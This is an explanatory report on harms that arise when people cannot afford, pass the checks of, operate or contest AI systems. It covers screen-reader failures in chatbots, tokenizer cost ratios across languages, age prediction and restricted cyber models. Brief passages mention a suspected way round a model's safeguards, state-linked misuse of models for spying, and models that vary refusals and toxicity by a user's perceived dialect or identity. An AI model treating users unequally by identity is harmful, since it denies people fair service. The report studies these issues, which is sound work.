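# Harms from who can use an AI system, direct it and contest its decisions

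## What these harms are and how they differ from bad outputs

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can harm people through what it produces, such as false medical advice, a slur or a loan refusal based on a mistake. It can also harm people when its output is sound but they cannot benefit from it. Some people cannot pay for the service or pass its sign-in checks. Others cannot use the screen, do not know what to tell the system, or have no way to get its decisions about them reviewed. Researchers in accessibility, medicine, human-computer interaction and algorithmic fairness have each studied parts of this problem.

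One example is *The CTRL + L UI is not accessible with a screen reader*, an undated bug report on the user forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. In it, a programmer describes highlighting some code and asking the assistant what it does. The answer appeared on the display, but the programmer's screen reader (software that reads the display aloud) did not speak it. The Tab key would not reach the answer, and the up arrow skipped over it. A sighted colleague could have read it and carried on working. The programmer did not complain about what the answer said, and had no way to find out. Cursor apologised and said it had not yet been able to add and test screen reader support, and had no timescale for doing so.

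By contrast, one person pointed an AI description tool at the label on a tube of topical medication and asked how to use it. The tool answered that they should chew four tablets twice a day. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) takes the story from a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind. The person had the app, could operate it, asked a sensible question and received a reply, so the only problem was that the reply was wrong.

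The programmer suffered an interaction-channel harm, which arises when a person cannot enter, operate, direct or challenge an AI system, whatever the quality of its outputs. The medicine label is an example of output harm, which comes from the content of what a system says or does. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the harm would remain if every output were perfect. The programmer would still hear nothing, but the person with the medicine would be fine.

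The two can compound each other, though. Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025), in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, reviewed 76 publications and identified the inability to verify a system's output as a pattern of harm particular to disability. Someone who cannot see a label has no way to check whether the tool has read it correctly. The survey participant avoided harm because the mistake was obviously absurd, but a wrong dose of the right tablets would have been much harder to catch.

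People who cannot use a chatbot can end up worse off than they were before chatbots existed, because other people can use one. *Making Immersive LLM Chat Experiences More Accessible* (Bailey, 2026) lists what they miss out on as knowledge, opportunity, utility, employability and entertainment. Missing out on entertainment alone is hard to call a harm. Employability is the strongest example on the list, because a programmer without the assistant competes with programmers who have it. The case for harm is stronger still where AI replaces something that worked. Wang and colleagues describe cheap automatic sign-language translation replacing human interpreters, which gives the impression of access but leaves Deaf people's needs unmet.

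### Who is on the path, and where it breaks

A user gives an AI system questions or tasks. A decision subject is a person about whom a system decides or advises, such as an applicant whose CV it ranks or a family flagged by a child-welfare screening tool. Decision subjects may never use the system themselves, but one person can be both. For example, a student taking a remotely proctored exam has to operate the proctoring software, which also judges the student, sometimes by treating uncontrolled eye movement as suspicious.

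A user has to get through four steps. Admission, or gaining access, requires affording the service, living where the company offers it and passing its checks. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, shut out many disabled people. Wang and colleagues also quote a wheelchair user whose Windows face login recognised their cat, but recognised them only when they got out of the chair and onto the floor.

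The next step is operation, which means working the screen, voice or other controls. Failure at this step is interface exclusion, which is what happened to the programmer. Elicitation is getting a system to deliver a capability it has by asking questions, giving it information and following up. The last step is using the answer, which includes picking out the right part and acting on it.

People can struggle both to elicit useful answers from an AI system and to use them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a randomised study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read a medical scenario and said what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. When the researchers gave the whole scenario directly to three large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots), the models named a relevant condition in 94.9%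 of cases. When participants questioned the models themselves, a relevant condition came up in only about 66% to 73% of conversations, and participants then named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

Performance therefore dropped at two points. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, which is a failure of elicitation. The later drop is a failure of use, since at most about half of the participants who were shown a relevant condition named one. The total drop of more than 60 percentage points is an elicitation gap, which is the difference between what a system achieves when given the full task directly and what a person achieves with it.

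The comparison group is relevant to the objection about harm because people were worse at naming a relevant condition with the chatbot than without it. Participants in the comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web search, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right kind of care. The models date from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), so the gap may well be different today.

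A decision subject can take none of these steps and still be affected by the decision. The system therefore needs contestability, which is the subject's practical ability to get the decision explained, reviewed and changed.

### The product model

A simple model puts the user's steps together. A person's chance of benefit is the product of the chances of passing each step:

P(benefit) = P(admission) × P(operation) × P(elicitation) × P(use)

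Each factor after the first is the pass rate among only the people who got through the earlier steps. As an invented example, suppose two groups use the same AI model and, for simplicity, that everybody who gets a good answer uses it. Group A passes admission, operation and elicitation at rates of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.80, while group B passes them at 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50.

| Of 1,000 people (invented numbers) | Group A | Group B |
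|---|---|---|
| Get in | 980 | 800 |
| Get in and can operate the system | 931 | 560 |
| Also elicit a useful answer | 745 | 280 |

About 74% of group A gets through all three steps, compared with 28% of group B. Group B's worst step still lets half its people through, but its overall rate is low because it is the product of three mediocre rates.

Making any one of three repairs alone would still leave group B well short of group A. Admitting everyone in group B raises its overall chance only to 0.35, an interface that everyone can operate raises it to 0.40, and perfect elicitation raises it to 0.56.

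A better AI model doesn't close the gap either. If the model's accuracy rises from 90% to 99%, group A's chance of a correct answer rises from 0.67 to 0.74, and group B's from 0.25 to 0.28. Both groups gain, but the gap between them grows from 0.42 to 0.46. An output evaluation, which sends fixed prompts to a model and scores the replies, would measure the model's improvement but not each group's chance of a correct answer or the gap between them.

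The model's main weakness is that its steps are not independent. Multiplying the rates is exact if each rate describes the people who passed the previous step. Rates from separate studies don't do this, because a survey about price covers one group of people and a screen-reader test covers another. A blind person stopped by a CAPTCHA might well have had trouble in the chat window too, in which case multiplying separate rates counts that person's exclusion twice.

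If the invented rates are treated as separate measurements of each whole group, the share of group B that gets through could be anywhere from zero, if the failures overlap as little as possible, to half, if they overlap as much as possible. For group A, the range is only 0.73 to 0.80. The estimate is therefore fairly precise for group A, which loses little, and very uncertain for group B, which loses most.

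Overlap also changes how much a repair helps. When the overlap is greatest, admitting everyone in group B brings in 200 more people, but none of them gets a useful answer.

Pass or fail is also a crude measure. In a February 2026 test build of the Firefox browser, screen readers did not read out the AI assistant's reply. rdoghi (2026) describes a workaround in *The Assistant response is not automatically read out loud by Screen Readers*. The user can move back to the reply's Copy button, then press the up arrow and read the text from end to start. The report gives the bug a lower severity grade because this workaround exists. Under the product model, a user who read the reply this way would count as having passed.

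### Neighbouring kinds of harm

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five types, two of which are closely related to the subject of this report. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system performs worse for some social groups than for others, and the people affected feel alienated, do extra work or lose the benefit of the service. In one speech recognition study they cite, the word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from historically marginalised groups, in areas such as housing, work and health care. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) applies both categories to generative AI and counts unequal access to information needed to take part in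 society as an allocative harm.

Interaction-channel harm cuts across this scheme. Shelby and colleagues sort mainly by what people suffer, whereas the line between channel and output concerns where the loss arises. A voice assistant that mishears an accent does quality-of-service harm at the operation step. A hiring tool that ranks men's CVs above women's does allocative harm, but through its output. Trouble contesting a decision falls under a different type again, interpersonal harm, as a loss of agency or control. (Shelby and colleagues themselves warn that their categories have grey areas and that several harms can occur at once.)

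The definitions also differ in who can be harmed. Quality-of-service and allocative harms concern disparities between social groups, while an interaction-channel harm can happen to anyone, though it may happen to some people more often than others. Bean and colleagues chose participants to resemble the UK adult population, and a participant did not have to belong to a disadvantaged group to leave out a symptom.

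For disability, these harms overlap heavily with quality-of-service harms. Wang and colleagues applied the Shelby scheme to the 76 publications they reviewed and found 175 instances of harm, with more in quality of service than in any other category. The count covers harms that researchers described, mainly between 2019 and 2023, and is weak evidence of how many people each harm affects.

Interaction-channel harms differ from "interaction harms", the term Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* for gradual changes in a person's behaviour, beliefs or relationships that build up through repeated use. Their example is a college student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety test, but the conversations slowly shape the student's decisions and emotional dependence.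 Overreliance is also an interaction harm. Interaction harms affect people who gained access to a system and kept using it, whereas interaction-channel harms affect people who got too little from it or could not challenge it.

The remedies can conflict. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) lists seamless design and lack of friction among potentially harmful patterns, because effortless interfaces encourage impulsive use. But friction makes a system harder to use for someone who navigates by screen reader. The review also includes a case of exclusion. At the time of one study it cites, ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chat history but keep their chats out of future training had to find a request hidden in an FAQ page. None of the study's participants managed to do so.

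A reply that gets worse because of who is asking is a borderline case. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues point to studies in which models varied their refusals of dangerous requests with the user's perceived identity, and showed more toxicity towards African American English than towards Standard American English. This is an output harm by the swap test, because a perfect reply would remove it. But the cause lies in how the person writes or what the model infers about their identity, so a test that sends each prompt once, in one dialect and with no information about the user, will miss it.

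## Who is let in: price, place, identity checks and restricted models

A company can publish an AI model and still leave most people unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access, which arguments about "open" and "closed" AI tend to confuse. Release means making a system or one of its parts available, such as the model's weights, which are the learned numbers needed to run it. Access means having what is needed to use that system or part. Meta released the weights of its Llama 3.1 405B model, but running it takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. OpenAI did not release GPT-4's weights, but a person with an ordinary laptop could use the model through OpenAI's website.

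Solaiman and colleagues divide access along three axes. Resourcing covers the hardware and money needed to run a system or pay someone else to run it. Technical usability covers whether people can reach and operate the system, which depends on its interface, its speed, the skill it requires and its age and country restrictions. Utility covers what people can get from the system once they have access, including whether it works well in their language and how long a text it can take.

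Each of these axes can cover more than one of the steps a user goes through. Technical usability, for example, includes both age limits, which stop people at admission, and badly designed screens, which stop them at operation. The framework is most helpful because it lists a risk beside every benefit. An easy interface helps novice criminals as well as novice programmers, so wider access isn't automatically better. Companies and governments restrict admission by price, place, age or identity checks, and vetting of applicants.

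### Price and the cost of a language

Charging for AI systems limits access by ability to pay, which has little to do with need. Solaiman and colleagues note that most popular models have a free version with usage limits. Price therefore rarely keeps anyone from using chatbots altogether. It matters more for long tasks and for developers building services for other people, because developers usually pay by the token.

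A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model handles as one unit. A program called a tokenizer does the cutting. Developers build tokenizers from collections of text dominated by English, so common English words tend to stay whole while words in many other languages break into pieces. The extra cost of a language is a simple ratio:

token cost ratio = tokens for a text in that language ÷ tokens for the same text in English

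*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured this ratio for seven current tokenizers, using 1,997 sentences of English news and their professional translations. The tokenizer from the French company Mistral split the English text into 53,975 tokens and the French into 70,724. The ratio is 1.31, so at the same price per token, feeding the model the news in French costs 31% more.

| Tokenizer (English = 1) | French | Hindi | Wolof | Khmer |
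|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k | 1.36 | 1.61 | 1.62 | 3.24 |
| Meta Llama 3 | 1.58 | 2.63 | 1.78 | 8.50 |
| Alibaba Qwen3 | 1.56 | 4.56 | 1.79 | 6.27 |
| DeepSeek | 1.55 | 2.90 | 1.75 | 6.46 |
| Google Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.64 | 2.43 |
| Mistral Tekken | 1.31 | 1.84 | 1.73 | 14.32 |

Serval measured the seventh tokenizer, used by Anthropic's recent Claude models, only on French and Chinese. It splits every text into more tokens than the others do, which its ordinary-looking French ratio of 1.45 doesn't show. The French news came to about 122,000 tokens with Claude and 71,000 with Mistral. Price comparisons therefore have to use the cost of a whole document, because the price per token can be badly misleading.

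Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia, needs more tokens than most languages to express the same text. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) compared 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found that Amharic takes 6.76 times as many tokens as English on OpenAI's o200k tokenizer. At $2.50 per million input tokens, a text of 10,000 tokens in English costs 2.5 cents to process, while the same text in Amharic takes 67,600 tokens and costs about 17 cents. A context window of 128,000 tokens (the most text the model can handle at once) holds only as much Amharic as would take about 19,000 tokens in English. Câmara founded a company that develops language models and so has an interest in the result, but the counts and the script are public.

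The ratio also depends on the kind of text. Câmara's figure for Yoruba is 3.14, but *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found 2.37 for 120 pieces of Python programming help, in which error names stay in English. It estimated that using Yoruba adds 18 cents per thousand short requests, which would deter hardly anyone. The lost context space is more serious, because an AI tutor can keep track of only 42% as much earlier conversation and explanation for a student working in Yoruba as for one working in English.

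Costs grow faster when an AI agent resends the whole history to the model at every turn of a long task. Google doubles its price for Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated the same long task in English and French, and the French version reached that threshold on its 29th turn, 12 turns before the English version. During those 12 turns, working in French cost 2.8 times as much as working in English.

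People can avoid some of this by switching models or by writing in English, if their English is good enough to explain what they need. Roy and colleagues warn that running a free model on one's own computer may not help, since Bengali took about 4.5 times as many tokens as English on two open-weight models and only 1.56 times as many on GPT-4o. But those two models are old, and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 does better on Hindi than OpenAI's tokenizer. Developers could do much more by changing the mix of languages they train tokenizers on. When Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of French and English, raising the French share from nothing to a quarter cut the ratio of French to English tokens from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising it to three quarters helped French little more and made English take more tokens.

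### Countries and nationalities

A company can exclude a country in its terms of service or block internet addresses from that country. Both restrictions apply to everyone there, whatever they want the model for. A determined user can often get around them by hiding their location with a virtual private network, which an honest user may be unwilling to do.

AI use differs by region. Microsoft uses data from its own platforms to estimate the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product. For the second quarter of 2026, the estimate was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the richer Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap between North and South has widened from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6, but the ratio of the North's rate to the South's has barely changed, from about 1.75 to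 1.78.

Much of the gap in these figures seems to arise before anybody reaches an AI company's sign-up page, so the figures are not a count of people refused. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts internet access at 90.1% in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing that quarter's AI use by internet access gives about 31% for the North and 23% for the South, which lowers the ratio between them from 1.8 to 1.3. This estimate is rough because the internet figures aren't limited to people aged 15 to 64. Language may explain part of the remaining gap. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where languages with little digital text predominate, even after adjusting for income and internet access.

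Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the estimates are also least reliable for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Blocks are common in these places. Microsoft estimates that the share of people using AI rose by 31% in Iran and 25% in Russia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Some of those people may be using local or Chinese products, and others may be getting round a block. The data don't separate these groups, so they can't show how much a person loses when one company refuses to serve them.

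Nationality is harder to check than location. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the country, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a product used by hundreds of millions of people and says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

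Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a way round Fable's safeguards, and replied that other public models could find the same software flaws. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the risk. Even so, the order shut out far more people than it named. They could still use Anthropic's other models, but individual users had no way to prove that they were eligible. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide around 1 July.

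### Age and identity checks

Age checks usually limit what people can do with a service rather than block them from using it. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, the user's stated age and the times of day when they are active. If the user is probably under 18, or if OpenAI isn't confident either way, OpenAI moves the account to a version for teenagers with less sexual, violent and self-harm content. Such a system could easily misclassify an adult who has a new account and is active at the same times of day as a student.

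OpenAI's accounts of the system include no error rates, but an invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 10,000 of them under 18, and restricts everyone whose estimated age is below a threshold. The age estimates for each group follow a bell curve, centred on 16 with a standard deviation of 3 years for minors, and on 35 with a standard deviation of 10 years for adults.

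| Threshold (invented data) | Minors treated as adults | Adults restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2,525 | 4,011 |
| 21 | 478 | 7,268 |
| 25 | 13 | 14,279 |

Raising the threshold from 18 to 21 catches 2,047 more minors and restricts 3,257 more adults, about 1.6 for each additional minor. Raising it from 21 to 25 catches only 465 more minors and restricts another 7,011 adults, about 15 for each additional minor. OpenAI's model estimates whether someone is under 18 rather than their exact age, but moving its cut-off has the same kind of effect.

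The number of adults who stay restricted also depends on how easily they can correct the mistake. With a threshold of 18, if 80% of the restricted adults manage to prove their age, 802 remain restricted. With a threshold of 25 and a correction process that works for 95%, 714 remain restricted. The stricter check therefore excludes fewer adults in the end, though more than three times as many have to prove their age to a stranger.

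ChatGPT users do this through a company called Persona, with a live selfie, a government identity document or, in some cases, both. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. Adults whom a new prediction has moved into the teenage version can verify at any time, but availability otherwise varies by account. Many of the adults in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* objected less to the extra step than to handing over personal details because a chatbot had misjudged them. Someone with no valid document and no usable camera has a more basic problem, and a selfie screen can itself be an interface that a disabled person cannot operate. (Appealing against a closed account is a different matter, since there the person has lost the service altogether.)

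### Models kept for selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a comparable tool. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company chose partners for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

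Some organisations with a strong claim to be in the programme were left out. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) leads the defence of American power plants, banks and other essential services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that CISA did not have the model two weeks after the launch, although some other government agencies did. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model's risks, but a briefing does not let an agency test its own systems. Defense One (2026) reported in June that CISA was about to get access, and that the process of choosing recipients had not been public.

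British banks also waited for access to Mythos. In mid-April, Anthropic's UK head said they would have it within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). At the end of May, the governor of the Bank of England said access still had not been worked out, according to the risk managers' association GARP. He argued that banks in different countries are too interdependent for each country to handle the danger alone.

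The White House also had a say in who got access to Mythos. It opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 companies, citing security and a shortage of computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied that capacity was a constraint. In June, after weeks of work with the government, it announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries.

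The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had the longest wait of these three. Members of the European Parliament called for it to have access in May, and Anthropic agreed in principle in June. The American order on foreign nationals then interrupted this plan, and Techzine reported that ENISA had lost its invitation while some other organisations kept the model. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, five months after the original announcement. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts this with OpenAI, which gave ENISA access to its new model within about a week of release. The European Commission has not said whether political pressure secured ENISA's access to Mythos 5.

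None of these reports describes an attack that earlier access would have prevented. The only sign of what the excluded organisations lost is indirect. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, an average of about 200 each. An organisation outside the programme might have found fewer, because Anthropic chose partners with important and often very large bodies of software. Organisations must also check and repair the flaws they find, and Anthropic says this work has become the bottleneck.

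Anthropic has since narrowed the restriction. Security teams and life scientists can apply for its latest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, while everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific tasks and the restricted one 75.3%. A scientist without special permission loses very little on tasks like these, but a security researcher whose work the safeguards block could lose much more and has to apply for the restricted model.

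### Weighing protection against exclusion

The best argument for restricting access is that the people harmed by a mistake are often not the ones who made it. If a company gives a criminal access to a powerful hacking tool, a hospital or its patients may suffer, though neither agreed to the risk. Chinese operators had already used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). A defender who waits three months for a model can catch up, but the theft of records can't be undone.

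Safeguards inside the model can't fully replace restrictions on who uses it, because Anthropic doubts that any company can currently make a model impossible to trick. Delaying wider access also gives defenders time to make repairs that would protect everyone, including people who never got access. That time was limited, because Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

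The argument for age restrictions is that mistaking a child for an adult can do more harm than mistaking an adult for a child. An adult placed in the version of ChatGPT for minors keeps their account, loses access to some content and can usually get the mistake corrected. A 14-year-old who is drawn into sexual role play or encouraged to self-harm may not recover so easily, and is less able to judge the risk beforehand. It can therefore be reasonable to restrict several adults to protect one child.

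The opposing argument is that companies see the harm from misuse but not the harm from turning legitimate users away. An attack carried out with their model makes the news and may bring a lawsuit. People who are turned away never appear in the usage records and usually don't know what they missed. A company that counts misuse but not exclusion will tend to set its restrictions too tight, even if its staff mean well. It may also favour applicants it already knows. Solaiman and colleagues warn that choosing people from a few priority fields can miss useful contributions nobody foresaw, and that regional blocks cause whole populations to fall behind in skill.

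Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, so its roughly 200 partners in June were at most about one in a thousand of them. The restriction may still be justified, because repairs by a few large software makers protect a great many users. But an assessment of it should count both the 10,000 flaws found and any that the remaining organisations could have found and fixed in the same months.

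Which argument is stronger depends on things that can be measured. For Mythos, investigators could compare partner organisations that joined in April with similar ones that joined in June. If the April group repaired flaws sooner and attackers exploited fewer of them, the difference would show how much harm the two-month wait did. Investigators would also need to know whether the attackers kept out by the restriction used another model instead, in which case the restriction did little for safety.

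An age check needs different evidence. OpenAI could test its model on people whose ages it knows and publish how often it mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors, along with the share of wrongly restricted adults who try to verify their age and succeed. In the invented example, moving the threshold from 21 to 25 is worthwhile only if letting one more minor through does more harm than restricting 15 adults, most of them briefly. Many people would accept that trade-off if verification took a minute and worked for nearly everyone, but far fewer would if a fifth of the adults remained restricted.

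Researchers do not yet know how many people would use an AI service if price or location did not stop them. To find out, a company could offer free credit to randomly chosen users in a country where few people pay, or charge by the document instead of the token in some languages, and see who starts using the model and for what. Where a government has ordered a block, researchers can survey people on both sides of the border who have similar incomes and internet connections. The June nationality order cut off hundreds of millions of users and, by Anthropic's account, left the same capability available elsewhere. It would be hard to defend on this kind of evidence unless the government knew of a much greater danger than the one Anthropic described.

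## Interfaces that some people cannot operate

Someone who can afford an AI service and has passed its checks still has to operate it. Most chatbots accept both typing and speech. Typing often works badly for people who can't see the screen, and speaking often works badly for people whose speech differs from most of the recordings that developers trained the software on.

### How a screen reader presents a chat

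Screen readers can turn a page into speech or braille, working mainly from the code behind it. For each item, the code should supply a role (such as button or heading), a name (such as "Copy") and sometimes a state (such as ticked). Users take in one item at a time and move around with keyboard commands, such as E for the next text box and B for the next button, so they can't find an AI system's reply at a glance as a sighted person can.

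If a developer gives a button a paper-clip icon but no name, a screen reader can announce little more than "button". Replies cause another problem because they appear after the page has loaded, often a few words at a time. Screen readers normally announce such changes only if the developer has marked that part of the page as a live region, so without the mark the user hears nothing when a reply arrives. Careless marking can be nearly as bad, because the screen reader may keep interrupting itself as each fragment arrives.

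Users also need to know where they are on the page. Keyboard focus is the place on the page that will respond to the next keystroke. When someone closes a pop-up window, focus should return to the button that opened it. If focus moves elsewhere, they may have to search the whole page for the conversation they were reading.

In *A Preliminary Evaluation of Generative AI Tools for Blind Users*, Leporini, Buzzi and Della Penna (2025) looked for such faults in four popular tools. Five accessibility experts took part, three of whom were blind and had more than 20 years' experience with screen readers. Each expert wrote a question, read the reply and asked for more detail, then moved between replies and copied one to use in another document.

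| | Announces that a reply is coming | Reads the reply out when ready | Headings for moving between exchanges | Copy button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | "You said", "ChatGPT said" | Doesn't identify the reply |
| Copilot | No | Yes | "You said", "Copilot said" | Doesn't identify the reply |
| Gemini | Yes | No, only announces that it has responded | The text of each question | Hidden in a menu |
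| Perplexity | Sometimes | No | None | Doesn't identify the reply |

The experts judged all four tools usable, but none of them had a shortcut back to the text box, and rereading a reply took many commands. One expert using Perplexity searched the page for the word "Response" until the right answer came up. Someone who had recently lost their sight would probably not think of this, so the study may well understate the difficulty for beginners. The study did not measure completion times, and the companies may have changed their pages since.

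All four pages scored above 90% for accessibility on Lighthouse, an automatic checker. Software like this can detect whether a button has a name, but it can't measure how long a blind person takes to find an answer.

Google (2025) gives a more detailed account of one product, the Gemini web app for education. The December 2025 conformance report covers 31 pages or functions and rates the app "Partially Supports" for use without vision, meaning that most functions work but some do not. The screen reader doesn't announce some status messages, including during image generation and in Deep Research, which produces long reports. One button has no name. After a user closes certain windows for managing or sharing chats, focus doesn't return to a logical place.

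The faults also affect people who can see. Some functions on the new chat page don't work from the keyboard alone, which excludes people who can't use a mouse. In the options menu, some names in the code don't match the labels on screen, which can cause problems for people who operate a computer by speaking the labels on its buttons. The chat management page loses some functions when a person with low vision enlarges it to 200%.

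Leporini and colleagues had found that users could reach every control on Gemini's main page with a keyboard. Google's tests covered many more features, which may explain the different result. Google also writes in its report that software can't determine the name, role or state of "most, if not all" components. Taken literally, that would call for the lowest rating under Google's own definitions, "Does Not Support". The specific faults listed beneath that sentence are narrower, so it may be a drafting error.

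A conformance report describes a product at one moment, and a later update can take away access that people already had. In July, *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA* (Darren12, 2026) reported that several ChatGPT features had stopped working properly with NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows. NVDA could read the menu items for Deep Research, web search and image creation, but pressing Enter often turned on the microphone instead. Darren12 was paying the same price for ChatGPT Plus as sighted subscribers but getting less from it.

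Three other forum users had noticed some of the same problems. Simulating a mouse click through NVDA got Deep Research working on the website. In ChatGPT's new Windows app, users could upload a file but couldn't reach the menu's other options. Darren12 blamed the introduction of GPT-5.6 but also wondered whether OpenAI was retiring some features. Nobody from OpenAI replied in the thread. The posts describe the faults in enough detail for OpenAI to reproduce them quickly, but they can't show how many people lost access.

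### From speech to text

A voice assistant usually handles speech in stages. Software detects when the person has started and finished speaking, and a speech recogniser turns the sound into text. A language model then writes a reply, which a synthesiser reads aloud. Some newer models take in sound directly and skip the transcript, but they still have to detect when the speaker has finished.

Many systems treat a long enough silence as the end of the person's turn. Suppose the limit is 0.8 seconds and someone who stutters wants to say "Please move my appointment to Tuesday at nine thirty". They get as far as "to", then block on the first sound of "Tuesday" for two seconds. The system stops listening after 0.8 seconds and passes only the first five words to the language model. The model can ask for the day, but the person may block on it again.

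If 30% of someone's sentences contain a pause over the limit, and the pauses are independent, their chance of getting through five sentences uninterrupted is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Raising the limit to 2.5 seconds would accommodate the two-second block, but everyone would wait 1.7 seconds longer for each reply. It would be better to let each user set the limit. Holding down a button while speaking also works, but not for people who use speech because they can't press buttons.

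Researchers usually measure the recogniser's mistakes by the word error rate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose the person completes the sentence and the recogniser returns "Please remove my my appointment Tuesday at nine thirty". It has substituted "remove" for "move", inserted a second "my" and deleted "to". That makes three errors in nine words, an error rate of 0.33. The transcript that stopped at "to" has four deletions, a rate of 0.44.

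The rate counts every mistake equally. It is 0.33 whether the recogniser turns "move" into "remove" or "thirty" into "dirty". A language model could easily guess that "dirty" meant "thirty", but it might respond to "remove" by cancelling the appointment.

For stuttered speech, the error rate also depends on what the researchers count as correct. If a speaker says "my my", a transcript with both words matches the sound but not the intended sentence. Error rates from two studies of stuttering are comparable only if both studies treated repetitions the same way.

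The error rates for Black and white speakers mentioned earlier come from a 2020 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, so the exact figures may not hold for current recognisers. The American Civil Liberties Union's legal filing *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) still cites that study, along with one from 2022, as evidence that commercial recognisers do significantly worse with non-white speakers. It also cites research by Robin Zhao and colleagues (2024) on deaf and hard of hearing speakers. According to the filing, several recognisers did ten times worse with these speakers and got every other word wrong on average. That implies a word error rate of about 0.5, compared with 0.05 for other people, which would mean four or five mistakes in the sentence about the appointment. Current recognisers may do better, but they would have to improve a great deal to close a tenfold gap.

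The American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* (2026), the source of the medicine-label story, also covers voice assistants. It draws on a survey of 1,070 disabled and 665 nondisabled AI users in the United States. The two groups were about equally likely to report that a voice assistant's mistakes had hurt them or made their lives harder: 121 disabled and 76 nondisabled participants did, or about 11% of each group.

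It made more difference to what the problem was like. Being misunderstood was especially troublesome for deaf people, people with speech disabilities and people with accents. Participants described constantly repeating themselves, changing how they spoke and even faking an accent. Some mistakes were more than frustrating, such as calls to ex-partners or the emergency services. (Dialect can also affect typed conversations, as discussed in the section on testing with real and simulated users.)

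The survey included only people who already used AI, so it missed anyone who had given up because they couldn't operate an AI system. Its figures for barriers are therefore probably too low. Even among these users, 10% of disabled participants had met an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI, compared with 4% of nondisabled participants.

### When the interface is a job test

A person who can't operate a chatbot can often do the task another way, but a job applicant has no alternative if the employer requires an automated test. *Working with the Machine* (Shock and Silverman, 2026) analysed responses from 362 participants in the same survey who had looked for work in the previous two years. Of these, 42% had taken an automated test or interview, and disabled and nondisabled candidates were equally likely to have done so.

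The differences appeared during the tests. Among disabled candidates, 10% ran out of time, compared with 5% of nondisabled candidates. When asked about any other trouble, 15% of disabled candidates (21 people) and 5% of nondisabled candidates (3 people) reported some. If three more nondisabled candidates had reported trouble, their rate would have been about 10%, so the size of this gap is very uncertain. Nearly three quarters of the candidates had a university degree. Candidates often couldn't tell whether a test used AI, so some of the tests may not have.

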